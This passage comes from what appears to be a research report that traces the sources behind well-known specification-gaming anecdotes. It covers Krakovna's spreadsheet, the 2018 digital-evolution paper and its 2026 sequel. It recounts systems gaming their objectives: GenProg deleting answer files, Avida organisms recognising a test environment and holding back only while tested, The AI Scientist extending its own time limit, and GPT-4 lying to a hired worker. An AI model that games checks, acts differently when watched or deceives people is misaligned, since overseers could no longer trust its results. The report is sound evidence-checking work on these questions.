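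### Additions, removals and lost caveats

The stored copy dates from April 2024, but its contents are probably from late 2022 or 2023, judging by its header and two missing entries. The header links to a sister spreadsheet for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though the objective rewarded only the right behaviour during training. DeepMind (2022) described that sister spreadsheet as a work in progress in October 2022. The missing entries are about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and the specification gaming spreadsheet later gained them.

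A later version survives in a third-party copy with the misleading title *Goal Misgeneralisation*. It has 69 entries, including nine new ones, and lacks two from the older copy. Six of the nine date from 2023, the latest year in the list, and none concerns the reasoning models behind many recent reports. Six also concern language models, which had only one entry in the older copy. Six of the additions come from papers, which still make up 71% of the list. The other three come from two social-media posts about Bing and a press article about Galactica, a Meta model that invented scientific references. Krakovna may have changed the live spreadsheet since, but 69 entries is far fewer than the "hundreds of examples" in the summary on Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*.

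The missing entries are the Roomba and a set of neural networks that evolved to sort edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The networks ignored the mushrooms and exploited the order of the data, in which the two kinds alternated. A third entry, about a skin-cancer model that treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy, was already missing from the April 2024 copy. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) and the blog post *How AI Agents Cheat* both mentioned that entry in November 2018.

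Neither copy includes a reason for any removal. The mushroom and skin-cancer entries both involve a classifier that picked up a quirk in its data, and Armstrong's commenter objected to the iris software for the same reason. Krakovna may therefore have applied her rule more strictly over time. The Roomba entry fits the rule well, so its removal more likely reflects doubts about the source.

The newer version also has a different format, in which each entry states the intended goal, the behaviour and the misspecified goal, which is the objective the system actually pursued. In the current version of her announcement, Krakovna thanks the researcher Peter Vamplew for help with more structured descriptions. The change makes her rule easier to apply, because a reader can check whether the behaviour scores well on the stated objective. Whether a behaviour counts as gaming sometimes depends on how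 the compiler words the intended goal. For example, Eurisko won a war-game tournament two years running with fleets of stationary, defenceless ships, which counts as gaming only because the newer entry gives the intended goal as winning within the "spirit of the game".

The two Bing entries do badly on this test. In one, the chatbot insisted that a date in December 2022 was still in the future, and in the other it threatened a philosophy professor. Both entries list predicting the most likely next word as the misspecified goal. It isn't obvious that a threat scores well on that objective, and some readers have objected that outsiders don't know how Microsoft trained or rewarded the model. The same difficulty arises with language models in general. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* considers a model that answers a question when it could have declined. If the people who labelled its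 training data would have preferred it to decline, the failure is goal misgeneralisation, and otherwise it is specification gaming. According to the post, such questions are likely to become harder to settle as systems grow more complicated.

Shorter descriptions have also cost the list some accuracy:

- The older copy describes an agent that makes a key reappear in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and warns that this may be an intended feature of the game. The newer copy calls it a flaw and leaves out the warning.
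- In the older copy, the *Elite Dangerous* entry quotes the developer's explanation that a networking issue caused the strange weapons. The newer one says that the AI exploited a bug.
- The older Lego entry correctly describes a reward for raising the block's bottom face above a threshold. The newer one has the agent maximising the height of that face. The 2020 post also describes the reward as height alone, and one of its authors has since confirmed that it was a fixed amount for passing three centimetres.
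- An entry about creatures that gained energy by suffocating themselves now describes creatures that ate their own children, which belongs to a different simulation.

Whoever made the third-party copy may have introduced some of these errors. Still, anyone tracing a claim should record which version of the list its author could have seen.

### A finding aid or a body of evidence

The spreadsheet mixes kinds of record that arguably don't deserve the same weight. A journal article and a stranger's tweet each fill one row, and an author who cites "around 60 examples" counts them equally. The *Elite Dangerous* entry is not an example of specification gaming at all if the ships learned nothing, because then no system was pursuing an objective. The entry remained in both copies even though a commenter had explained the problem under the post that the spreadsheet credits for it.

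Sorting by format would not solve this, however. The video of the creature that escapes through the ceiling comes from the person who made it, whereas the paper cited for the soccer robot repeats what somebody told Russell. The video is the better record of who saw the behaviour.

Krakovna offered the list as a resource for research and discussion, and it gives the source of each example. One user explained that, before the list existed, he often had to make up an example in conversation and couldn't be sure that anything like it had happened. With the list, he could name a case and point to its source. A mixed list works well for that purpose because the listener can look up the cited example and decide whether to believe it.

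That defence does not cover authors who cite the total. The number of rows depends on Krakovna's judgement, on who used the form, and on whether she gave two tricks in one game one row or two. The newer version has corrected at least one source. It now lists the soccer robot under its builders' names, with Ng and colleagues as the paper that cites them, though it gives "Andre" as "Andrew". But the third-party copy has no credit column, so a reader who starts from it cannot see that ten of its entries came through Branwen and thirteen through the digital-evolution paper.

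## How the digital-evolution paper and its 2026 sequel gathered their accounts

Krakovna took more of her entries from the digital-evolution paper than from any other compilation. Her spreadsheet mostly points to documents, but Lehman and colleagues asked researchers to describe what happened in their own experiments. Their paper is therefore partly a compilation and partly a set of first-hand accounts, and anyone tracing the stories has to decide which it is for each one.

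### Ninety submissions and an offer of co-authorship

Researchers had told each other these stories for years, in laboratories and at conferences, without writing them down. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons. Many scientists think surprise is too subjective for a research paper. The surprising behaviour was usually irrelevant to the research question or got in the way of answering it. And by convention, papers report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one.

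The organisers gathered their 90 submissions through a call to digital-evolution mailing lists. They made everyone behind a chosen submission a co-author, an approach they took from Tim Taylor, who had tried it on an earlier paper. The finished paper has 53 authors and contains 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers.

Co-authorship ties each story in the two categories that deal with gaming to at least one named person who was involved in the work or, in one case, taught the course where it happened. Co-authorship also gave contributors an incentive to tell a good story, because a dull one was unlikely to earn them a publication. The organisers don't describe the submissions they turned down, so readers cannot tell whether they rejected any as doubtful or only as less entertaining.

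### What the fact-checking consisted of

Lehman and colleagues call their paper a "fact-checked collection" of first-hand accounts, but they describe no checking procedure. They don't say whether anyone compared the stories with laboratory records, questioned a second witness or reran a program. Readers can see the list of authors, the references, and links to eight videos, five of which show behaviour from the two gaming categories.

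Some experimenters had investigated their own results thoroughly at the time. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected slow progress, but the algorithm produced near-perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no fault in the algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator and discovered that an enormous braking force could exceed the largest number the program could store and roll over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have destroyed both.

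Other details come only from memory. In one experiment, small robots that had found food were expected to switch off their lights so that competitors wouldn't notice. Some kept their lights on and drove behind the food, where the others couldn't see the light. The only source for this detail is a "personal communication".

Lehman and colleagues argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise, which is reasonable, since nobody else can. But a claim about specification gaming concerns what the system did and why it scored well, and code or logs are better evidence of that than memory.

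### About half the anecdotes are specification gaming

The organisers sorted the anecdotes into four categories. In "misspecified fitness functions", the scoring rule rewarded something the researchers didn't want. "Unintended debugging" covers evolved solutions that exploited faults in software or hardware. The other two cover results that exceeded expectations and results that resembled something in biology.

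The paper has only 27 stories under their own headings, and the organisers do not explain how they count 32. Some headings combine work led by different researchers, and counting that work separately gives 33.

| Category | Headings | Stories after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | 5 | 8 |
| Unintended debugging | 6 | 8 |
| Exceeded expectations | 8 | 9 |
| Convergence with biology | 8 | 8 |
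| Total | 27 | 33 |

One of the 33 accounts is about an electronic circuit evolved by Adrian Thompson, who is not among the authors. Leaving it out gives 32, which may be how the organisers counted.

The first two categories contain 16 stories, but not all of them are gaming. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to reach a target, and it did so even though a programming error had disabled its main motor. It turned its elbow away and whipped it back, so that the whole robot swung round. Another case is debatable. The experimenters had disabled a robot's gripper, expecting the arm could then only push a box. The arm learned to strike the box in a way that forced the gripper open, and then carried the box. It achieved the stated goal and broke only a restriction the experimenters thought they had imposed.

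That leaves 14 clear cases, or 15 with the gripper. The third category could add one more, a six-legged robot that had to walk as fast as possible without its feet touching the ground. The researchers thought this was impossible, but the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues count this as a legitimate solution. In the sequel, Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that lay down and pushed itself along with its hips. They compare it to the six-legged robot but classify it as reward hacking.

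Most of the remaining stories don't involve gaming, such as those about evolved dance music that clubs played without saying where it came from and self-copying programs that turned into parasites. Citing the paper as 32 examples of specification gaming therefore overstates the number by about a factor of two.

### Retold experiments

The 2018 paper repeats some of these stories from earlier publications. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. The algorithm found layouts with excellent scores, but an expert dismissed them as chaotic piles of rock that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept. Lehman and colleagues quote that verdict from a 1999 paper by Schoenauer and three co-authors.

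The most famous retelling is of an experiment Karl Sims published in 1994, in which he evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. To get walking creatures, he rewarded average speed over ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that picked up speed by falling over, and some extended the movement with a somersault. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before he measured its movement. He is one of the 53 authors, so he approved the retelling, but it describes the same experiment.

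### The carbon atoms and the tic-tac-toe player

For at least two of the gaming stories, no earlier account is cited. Unless somebody finds one, the 2018 paper is their first record.

One account comes from William Punch, who worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new structure like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. Punch's team used the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms as the fitness function. The algorithm achieved very low energies by placing all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, the team asked why the physics model had allowed it. After the physicists corrected the model, the algorithm found low energies by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

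Lehman and colleagues don't say which formula the model used, but a textbook formula shows how this could happen. The Buckingham potential gives the energy of two atoms at a distance *r* as

*E*(*r*) = *A*e^(−*Br*) − *C*/*r*⁶,

where *A*, *B* and *C* are positive constants. The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. The formula works at the distances where atoms normally sit. As *r* approaches zero, however, the first term only rises to *A*, while the second pulls the total down without limit. Atoms that almost coincide then have the lowest energy of all, and an algorithm that makes random jumps can land there. A programming error could have had the same effect, for example if the code skipped pairs of atoms at distance zero. The published account includes neither the code nor the year, the physicists' names or the second law that the algorithm broke.

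The other story dates from 1997, when Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate AI course at the University of Texas at Austin. The final project was a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. Most entries searched through possible moves, but one was an evolved neural network. It calculated the coordinates of its moves with an exponential function, so a small change inside the network could move its choice a long way. For instance, an input of 14 gives *e*¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

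The network won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. An opponent that stored the board as a square grid with 1.2 million cells on each side would have needed more than a trillion cells, far more than a classroom computer could hold in 1997.

Miikkulainen is an author of the 2018 paper, so it is a primary source for the tournament. Lehman and colleagues credit evolution with discovering that distant moves win, but they don't say which opponents the network played while it was evolving. If those opponents crashed too, evolution selected the trick because it worked. If they didn't, the distant moves may have been a side effect of the exponential function and happened to win the tournament. Retellings cannot settle this. AI Futures, for example, describes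 the strategy as evolved and cites the 2018 paper as its source.

### A sequel by the compilers of both collections

Aaron Dharna's five co-authors on the sequel include Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, two of the three lead organisers of the 2018 paper, and Victoria Krakovna. The same small group has therefore helped choose the contents of the spreadsheet and both anecdote papers, so agreement between these three sources is weak evidence that anyone has checked a story independently.

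In their call for anecdotes, Dharna and colleagues asked for cases where AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They said such stories usually circulate orally, "meaning we do not know to what extent they are true". People who knew a story second-hand could suggest whom to ask for a first-hand account. The organisers also approached researchers who had told them stories before, for example over drinks at a conference. They provided a sample anecdote to show the length, detail and "surprise factor" they wanted.

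This time the contributors did not become co-authors, because co-authorship had caused "many challenges" in 2018. Instead, the organisers named them in the text and promised to let them read the paper before publication. That helps prevent misquotation, but a contributor who misremembers an experiment will approve the mistake.

Dharna and colleagues describe more of their checking than the 2018 organisers did. They list their sources, mark the researchers' own words as quotations, and say that they asked some authors to clarify their published accounts. They also corrected at least one popular story. Press reports had said that the language model GPT-4 hired a person on its own initiative to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. In fact, the researchers who ran the test suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and operated the browser. The model's only independent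 choice was to lie to the worker that it had a vision impairment.

Mistakes still got through. In a quotation about poker matches in 2015 and 2017, the editors inserted the words "just one year later".

Of the 26 anecdotes, 15 are clear cases of gaming by this report's definition. Four are debatable, including the humanoid and a controller for a fusion reactor. The controller kept the plasma stable, as its designers wanted, but used magnetic coils meant for another purpose and put the machine under mechanical strain. The other seven include superhuman play in Go and poker, the CAPTCHA test, and a language model's remark that it was probably being tested.

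### A "new" account of a 2017 result

Dharna and colleagues present 16 anecdotes as told for the first time, but in their list of sources they call them only "new to this collection". This is a weaker claim, because a story that is new to a collection may already have been published elsewhere. Six of the 16 contain no quotation from anyone involved.

One of the six is about CycleGAN, a system that learns to convert images from one style to another. Chu and two colleagues published the finding in 2017. In their experiment, one network, *G*, turns an aerial photograph *x* into a street map, and a second, *F*, turns the map back into a photograph. Training penalises any difference between *F*(*G*(*x*)) and *x*, and a third network checks whether the map looks like a real map. The designers hoped that *G* would learn what the photographs show, for instance that a certain cluster of pixels is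 a building.

But a street map cannot show everything in a photograph. *G* learned to encode the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see, and *F* learned to decode it. In one example, black dots on a white roof in the original photograph reappeared in the reconstructed one, even though the map showed only plain grey there. The system satisfied the written objective without learning the conversion its designers wanted.

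This is a sound case of specification gaming, but the sequel adds no experiment to it. Dharna and colleagues describe it in the third person and credit the 2017 paper throughout. A contributor may have sent them an account privately, which would explain the label, but they don't mention receiving one.

The account of PAIRED, a method for training game-playing agents, is new in a different way. PAIRED uses two agents and an adversary that sets their tasks and earns a reward when one agent outperforms the other. The researchers tried it on a simulated robot whose joints the adversary could make harder to move. The adversary apparently learned to tell the agents apart and hindered only one, which increased the adversary's reward without teaching that agent anything useful. The method was published in 2020, but Dharna and colleagues say the details of the collusion are new, so the sequel may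 well be the first record of the behaviour.

Two more of the 16 are separate exploits from a single project, a 2019 benchmark based on the video game *StarCraft II*. In one, agents earned points for damaging enemies whose shields could recover, so they let the shields recover and attacked again.

All 16 accounts in the 2026 sequel describe projects published or released by 2024, so they provide little evidence of how systems behaved in 2026. The oldest account goes back to a computer search that Mario Krenn started in March 2014.

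### How much a witness can establish

Jakob Foerster's account of the second *StarCraft* exploit shows why witnesses are useful. In the first experiments, the agents' rewards rose steadily, and the researchers thought training was going well. When they watched the games, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. Control then passed to the game's built-in computer player, which was good enough to win. A graph of the rewards would not have revealed this, and there was no need to mention it in a paper on the finished benchmark.

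A witness can also describe what happened after a fix, which is evidence about the cause. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for reaching screens that differed from those it had seen. The agent stayed near some animated water and flowers, because their movement kept producing slightly different images. Whidden raised the amount of difference needed for a reward, and the agent began to explore. That supports his explanation, since the behaviour stopped when he removed the proposed cause. The PAIRED researchers have no comparable test and acknowledge that they never fully established how the adversary recognised the two agents.

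Accounts like these rarely include the number of runs or how many went wrong. Foerster mentions "the first experiments" without giving a number, and Punch's story has no figures. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their systems surprise them, but concede that the answers would still be self-reports.

Another weakness is that the accounts rely on memory. Miikkulainen's tournament took place 21 years before the paper that describes it, and a story retold many times may have become neater. The physicists who worked with Punch are unnamed, as is whoever entered the tic-tac-toe network, so a dispute over either story would be hard to resolve.

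Outsiders can check a claim more easily when there is a record of the behaviour. For example, the researchers whose agent found the scoring bug in Qbert published a video, and anyone with the game can look for the same bug.

Records also help when the witnesses have a stake in the story. Dharna and colleagues include an anecdote about The AI Scientist, a program that runs experiments and writes papers about them. Clune helped create the program, and Cong Lu, another of the sequel's authors, supplied new details. When one experiment exceeded its two-hour limit, the program edited its own code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster. The developers published the edited code, so readers can check the account themselves. Nobody can check the carbon experiment in the same way unless Punch or the physicists kept the program.

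## From a paper, textbook or talk back to the experiment

Most people encounter these stories outside the two compilations, in a research paper, a lecture or an online discussion. Whether they can trace a story back to an experiment depends on what the author cites and what the cited document contains.

### How six works cite their examples

Four of the six works in this convenience sample appeared earlier in this report: the 2026 sequel, the study of reasoning models by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Rogero's review, and the AI Futures article that retells the tic-tac-toe tournament. The other two are lecture slides from Brown University (2024) on how reward shaping goes wrong, and a forum answer to a request for strong real-world evidence about AI risk. The sample contains no textbook or popular book, and six works are too few to estimate a rate.

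| Work | Kind | What it cites, and for what | Where a reader ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dharna and colleagues | Research paper | The 2018 anecdote paper and the DeepMind post, for general claims | At a compilation |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Research paper | The DeepMind post, for the claim that gaming is common in training | At a compilation |
| Rogero | Review | The DeepMind post, for three named examples | One step short of the first records |
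| AI Futures | Article | The 2018 anecdote paper, for the tic-tac-toe player | At the first record |
| Brown University | Lecture slides | Nothing, on the slide about the bicycle | Nowhere |
| Forum answer | Online discussion | Krakovna's spreadsheet, for a Roomba | One step short of the first record |

AI Futures cites the earliest known account of that tournament, but only because that account happens to be the 2018 paper. If the article had used Schoenauer's impossible rock layouts instead, the same citation would have missed an earlier description, which he and his co-authors published in 1999.

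The sequel, by Dharna and colleagues, is the clearest case of collective citation. In the introduction, they cite the 2018 paper for the claim that learning algorithms "often" get round their designers' constraints or game the system. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda from 2016, for the claim that reinforcement-learning agents "routinely" find loopholes in reward functions. Later they call such models "exceptionally prone" to hacking the objective, and cite the agenda again, along with the DeepMind post and one other paper.

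These are all claims about frequency, but no one can calculate a rate from the anecdotes or the DeepMind post. In the same introduction, Dharna and colleagues write only that language models "can" manipulate a labelling system, and they cite a single paper for this. The strongest words about frequency therefore accompany the citations that are hardest to trace to a particular experiment. Lehman and colleagues use the 2016 agenda more cautiously, citing it to show that many researchers worry about reward functions with perverse results, which a research agenda can show.

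The sequel's citations can also make the support look broader than it is. The 2018 paper and the DeepMind post share authors with the sequel, so they add little outside support. Dharna and colleagues cite the 2020 journal version of the anecdote paper, while the spreadsheet lists the paper under 2018, so a reader who matched references by author and year would count it twice.

### The boat race

Rogero tells the story of the boat race and cites the DeepMind post, which in turn cites the AI company OpenAI. The spreadsheet copy *Specification Gaming Examples* also lists OpenAI's post as the origin. That post, *Faulty reward functions in the wild* by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, was published in December 2016 with a video of the boat. The post is the first record and also a primary source, because OpenAI trained the agent.

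In the game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and the agent's reward was its score. It learned to circle in one place, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20% higher than human players.

An agent that earns points by circling will eventually outscore one that finishes the race, provided the game allows enough time. Suppose finishing is worth *F* points in total, and each loop takes *T* seconds and earns *k* points. After *t* seconds of circling, the agent has *kt*/*T* points, which exceeds *F* once *t* is greater than *FT*/*k*. If finishing were worth 1,000 points and a five-second loop earned 60, circling would pull ahead after about 83 seconds.

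The comparison with human players is the most useful detail in the story, because it shows that the behaviour did well on the written objective. A boat that circled and scored badly would simply have failed to learn. But the detail tends to drop out. The spreadsheet entry, for example, describes an agent that goes in a circle hitting the same targets instead of finishing, and a reader who has only that sentence cannot tell gaming from failure. (The comparison has its own limit. People who play a racing game are presumably trying to win the race, so the 20% doesn't show how well a person could score by circling.)

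Some writers credit the boat race to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei also co-wrote. That paper appeared in June 2016, six months before the blog post about the race, and neither the spreadsheet nor the DeepMind post cites it as the source. Anyone who cites it for the race has almost certainly confused the two documents, which share an author and a subject.

### The soccer robot and the bicycle

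The story of the soccer robot that vibrated against the ball is older and less well documented. The 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues only repeats what the robot's builders had told Stuart Russell, a co-author.

The paper is still the earliest document in the chain. It also qualifies as a primary source, though only barely, because the story came from people who had built the robot. But they told it in a personal communication, so later readers have no footage or other record to inspect and can't find out how many training runs ended in vibration.

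Ng and colleagues needed the story because their paper is about preventing such failures. Reward shaping adds a bonus *F* whenever the agent moves from one state *s* to another state *s*′. They proved that the bonus leaves the best strategy unchanged if it has the form

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where Φ gives every state a fixed value and *γ* is the discount on later rewards. The idea is easiest to see without discounting, when *γ* is 1. An agent that goes round a loop returns to the state where it started, so everything it gained on the way up it loses on the way down, and the bonuses add up to zero.

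The soccer robot's bonus lacked this form. If the robot earns a point for each touch of the ball and loses none for moving away, it can keep earning points by repeatedly touching the ball and backing off. The corrected rule assigns a value of 1 to contact with the ball and 0 to any other position. The robot then gains a point when it touches the ball and loses it when it backs off, so vibrating against the ball earns no net points.

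The same reasoning applies to the spreadsheet's version of the circling bicycle, in which moving away from the goal carried no penalty. If the bicycle moves two metres closer to the goal and then two metres away on each lap, it earns two metres' worth of reward every time.

Brown University's slides, which present the bicycle and then robot soccer as failures of shaping, give a different explanation. In their version, the designers reward the agent for reaching the goal and add a bonus for balancing. The balancing bonuses may then outweigh the reward for arriving, or the agent may avoid turning towards the goal because it might fall. A bonus of *b* at every step, discounted by *γ*, adds up to *b*/(1 − *γ*) if the agent never stops. With *γ* at 0.99, a balancing bonus of 0.02 adds up to 2, so riding in circles forever would earn more than reaching a goal worth 1.

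Either fault could send a bicycle round in circles. Penalising movement away from the goal fixes the fault described in the spreadsheet, but may do nothing for the one in the slides, which recommend carefully balancing the sizes of the two rewards. The slides also describe what an agent "may learn", whereas the spreadsheet reports what an agent did. An author who relied on the slides would be citing a possibility, and might not realise that somebody had run an experiment.

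### The organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria's story comes from research with Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. He was studying how these digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. An organism can succeed either by performing tasks that speed up its copying or by being robust, so that mutations do it little harm. Ofria wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to stop the organisms from copying themselves any faster.

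According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria set the system to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. He found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to respond to those inputs by not copying themselves, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment.

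He next used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose slowly, because the organisms now performed the helpful tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test.

An invented example shows why that was enough. Suppose that performing the task doubles an organism's offspring, and that a mutation makes organisms perform it half the time. Half of such mutants survive the test, and their descendants then multiply on average 1.5 times as fast as their rivals. Relative to an ordinary line, the expected size of a mutant's line after *n* generations is

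0.5 × 1.5ⁿ,

which is 0.75 after one generation and 1.125 after two. The mutant faces the test once, but its descendants collect the benefit in every generation. (Further mutations would bring further tests, which this sum ignores.) Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. That left no separate test for the organisms to detect.

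The spreadsheet lists a different original source, a 2001 *Nature* paper by Wilke, Ofria and three co-authors with "survival of the flattest" in its title. Lehman and colleagues cited that paper in 2018, but as background for their words about high mutation rates. They gave no source for the story itself. Whoever filled in the spreadsheet row seems to have mistaken the nearest reference for the source of the anecdote.

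The *Nature* paper is three pages long and is about a different question, so it is unlikely to fully describe a method that went wrong. The best candidate for the first record is Ofria's own 2018 account, which appeared 17 years after the research it describes. An earlier version may well exist in a magazine or a recorded talk.

The same substitution may affect other rows. The spreadsheet gives a 2005 paper about the video game NERO as the source for robots that learned to wriggle up walls. Lehman and colleagues cite that paper when they introduce the game, but they say the wriggling happened during development, before the polished version was released. An author who copies either reference without opening the paper may cite a source that never mentions the behaviour.

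The spreadsheet's summary of Ofria's story is fairly faithful, but it stops where the organisms beat the randomised test and leaves out the fix that worked. A reader who knows only this version could reasonably conclude that the organisms had defeated every countermeasure. The summary also calls Ofria "a researcher", and the author column names Wilke first, so a reader would probably ask Wilke about it instead of Ofria.

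### The empty list and the deleted files

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution. It changes the code, runs each altered version on a set of tests, and breeds from the versions that pass the most. Its users want working software, but GenProg can only count passed tests.

Lehman and colleagues tell three stories about GenProg. In one, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. A test that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have caught this.

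In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code then gave full marks to it and all the others. The third story is about programs that slept forever and so never reached a limit on processor time.

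Lehman and colleagues cite Weimer's 2013 conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, for the empty list and the sleeping programs, and both are on his slides. They cite Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, for the deleted files. That paper never mentions any such deletion, which makes this what Greenberg calls a dead-end citation.

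It probably does lead to the right project. Schulte and colleagues extended the method from source code to assembly code, the low-level instructions that source code is translated into, and Weimer's slide about the deleted file is about assembly repairs. The deletion could easily have happened under the conditions they describe, because nothing stopped a mutated program from running arbitrary code. They tested the programs inside a virtual machine to protect their computers, and left out two benchmark programs because the tests did not sufficiently isolate "runaway and ill-behaved variants". The 2010 paper is therefore most likely the paper on the experiment, and the 2013 slides are the earliest record of the exploit found so far.

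The spreadsheet has the better source here, because it cites Weimer's talk for both the empty list and the deleted files. Its missing hyphens suggest that somebody copied the words from the slides. In the spreadsheet, the test compares "youroutput.txt" with "trustedoutput.txt", and the solution is to delete "trusted-output.txt". Weimer's slide has a hyphen in all three names, but the first two names break across lines just after the hyphen, where copying from a PDF often removes it. The third hyphen is in the middle of a line.

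It is less clear who observed the empty list than who observed the deleted file. Weimer helped create GenProg, but Lincoln Laboratory ran the sorting test, so he may be passing on what its staff told him. The deleted file comes from his own group's research. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer also co-wrote the 2018 paper, so its version is a first-hand account despite the bad reference.

The 2018 account is also longer than the one on the slide, which leaves out the sudden perfect scores and the other candidates that benefited. These details may be accurate memories, but no cited document confirms them. They also change the interpretation. According to the spreadsheet, GenProg "learns to delete the target output files". In the 2018 account, one candidate deleted the files and the rest got perfect scores without doing anything new, so counting every perfect score as a case of gaming would count the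 same exploit many times.

Weimer's slides contain further cases that neither compilation includes. In one, a web server had a security hole in how it handled POST requests, which send data to the server. GenProg closed the hole by removing POST requests altogether, and all five tests for normal behaviour still passed. When the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair. In another case, two pieces of testing software interpreted an error code differently, and GenProg made the program crash every time because one of them recorded the crash as a pass.

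Weimer explains the bad repairs by arguing that a repair can be no better than the weaker of the repair technique and the tests. In the web server case, better tests alone produced a better repair, which supports his explanation. He advises test writers to ask whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass their tests.

The 2010 paper cited in 2018 is more reassuring. Schulte and colleagues warn that a repair could damage functions that no test protects, but add that this "has not been a problem in practice". They were writing about the assembly version, and Weimer places the web server in GenProg's earliest days, so the two statements may both be true. Neither document shows how often GenProg gamed its tests. The 2010 paper reports how many runs out of 100 produced a valid repair for each program, which averaged 34 for assembly code, but not what went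 wrong in the rest.

### The Roomba that drove backwards

The Roomba story began as a tweet by somebody using the name Custard Smingleigh. The number in the tweet's web address encodes the time of posting, which was 7 or 8 November 2018, depending on the time zone. Technology blogs were writing about Krakovna's list that month. The tweet may have been a response to that publicity, in which case the list helped prompt a story that was later added to it.

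The story reached the spreadsheet through a Tumblr blog, and the spreadsheet quotes the tweet in the first person. The forum answer then copied the quotation from the spreadsheet. The person asking had pointed out that nearly all the examples in such collections come from demonstrations and toy environments, and wanted cases from systems in real use. The answer gave the Roomba story, with the comment "I guess this counts as real-world?", and two stories about Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

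The wording stayed the same through all these steps, but what had been an amusing Twitter anecdote about somebody's vacuum cleaner became, in the forum, a candidate for the strongest real-world evidence of specification gaming. The forum discussion was also contributing to a project to collect evidence on AI risk. Nobody along the way had added a video, the code or a second witness. The person who posted the answer was openly unsure, and a later citation could easily leave out that doubt.

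The story is plausible. If *v* is the robot's speed and *b* is 1 when something presses the front bumper and 0 otherwise, the owner's reward might have been

*r* = |*v*| − *cb*,

where *c* is the penalty for a bump. A Roomba in reverse can hit things without pressing the front bumper, so it collects the full reward for speed. This works only if the reward ignored direction. If driving backwards counted as negative speed, reversing would have been the worst choice available, and the tweet leaves the point open.

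The forum answer also helps to date the removal of the Roomba entry. The answer quotes both the Roomba and the Bing stories, but neither stored copy of the spreadsheet has both, so the live list must have once contained them together. The Roomba entry was therefore removed after the Bing entries were added, and anyone who read the list in between could have cited the Roomba entry in good faith.

Authors who want to cite a physical robot that reversed to earn its reward can use a better-documented case from the same spreadsheet. In a 2004 paper on teaching with Lego robots, Peter Vamplew described a robot that was rewarded for staying on a track and could turn left, turn right or move forward. It learned to back up along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, which let it avoid the curve ahead. Vamplew contributed the example to Krakovna's list himself. It supports the same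 point as the Roomba story but does not confirm that story.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

The CAPTCHA story differs from the other five because it comes from a staged test. In 2023 the evaluation organisation METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, examined GPT-4 before its release to see whether it could act on its own. During the test, the model lied to a hired worker about having a vision impairment.

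Two main accounts date from that year. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 covers the episode in a few lines, in which the model contacts the worker and makes its excuse. METR's account gives more detail about the people involved. METR ran the test, so its account is the primary source, but OpenAI's report seems to have come out a few days earlier, which would make it the first record.

Many press reports followed the shorter version and went further, crediting GPT-4 with the whole plan, an error the 2026 sequel corrects. The test showed that a model with human help would deceive someone when the truth might have stopped its task. It would have shown planning and an ability to act in the world if the model had thought of hiring a person and arranged it unaided.

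The CAPTCHA test is a doubtful example of specification gaming. The task was to get past the CAPTCHA, and the worker's solution did that, so the written objective and the intended result did not differ. The April 2024 copy of the spreadsheet has no entry for it. Dharna and colleagues say they mostly exclude staged demonstrations of manipulative behaviour, a description that fits this test, though they make one exception. Authors who list it alongside the boat race are grouping a test of deception with an unplanned exploit.

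### The chains side by side

In the table below, each step goes from a document to one it cites or credits, starting from the work named in the second column. Independent confirmation means somebody outside the original team reran the experiment or inspected its records. The two GenProg stories have separate rows because different people observed them.

| Example | Steps to the first record | Type of first record | Independent confirmation |
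|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | 2, from Rogero through the DeepMind post | Laboratory blog post with video | None identified |
| Soccer robot | 1, from the spreadsheet | Theory paper that relays a personal communication | None identified |
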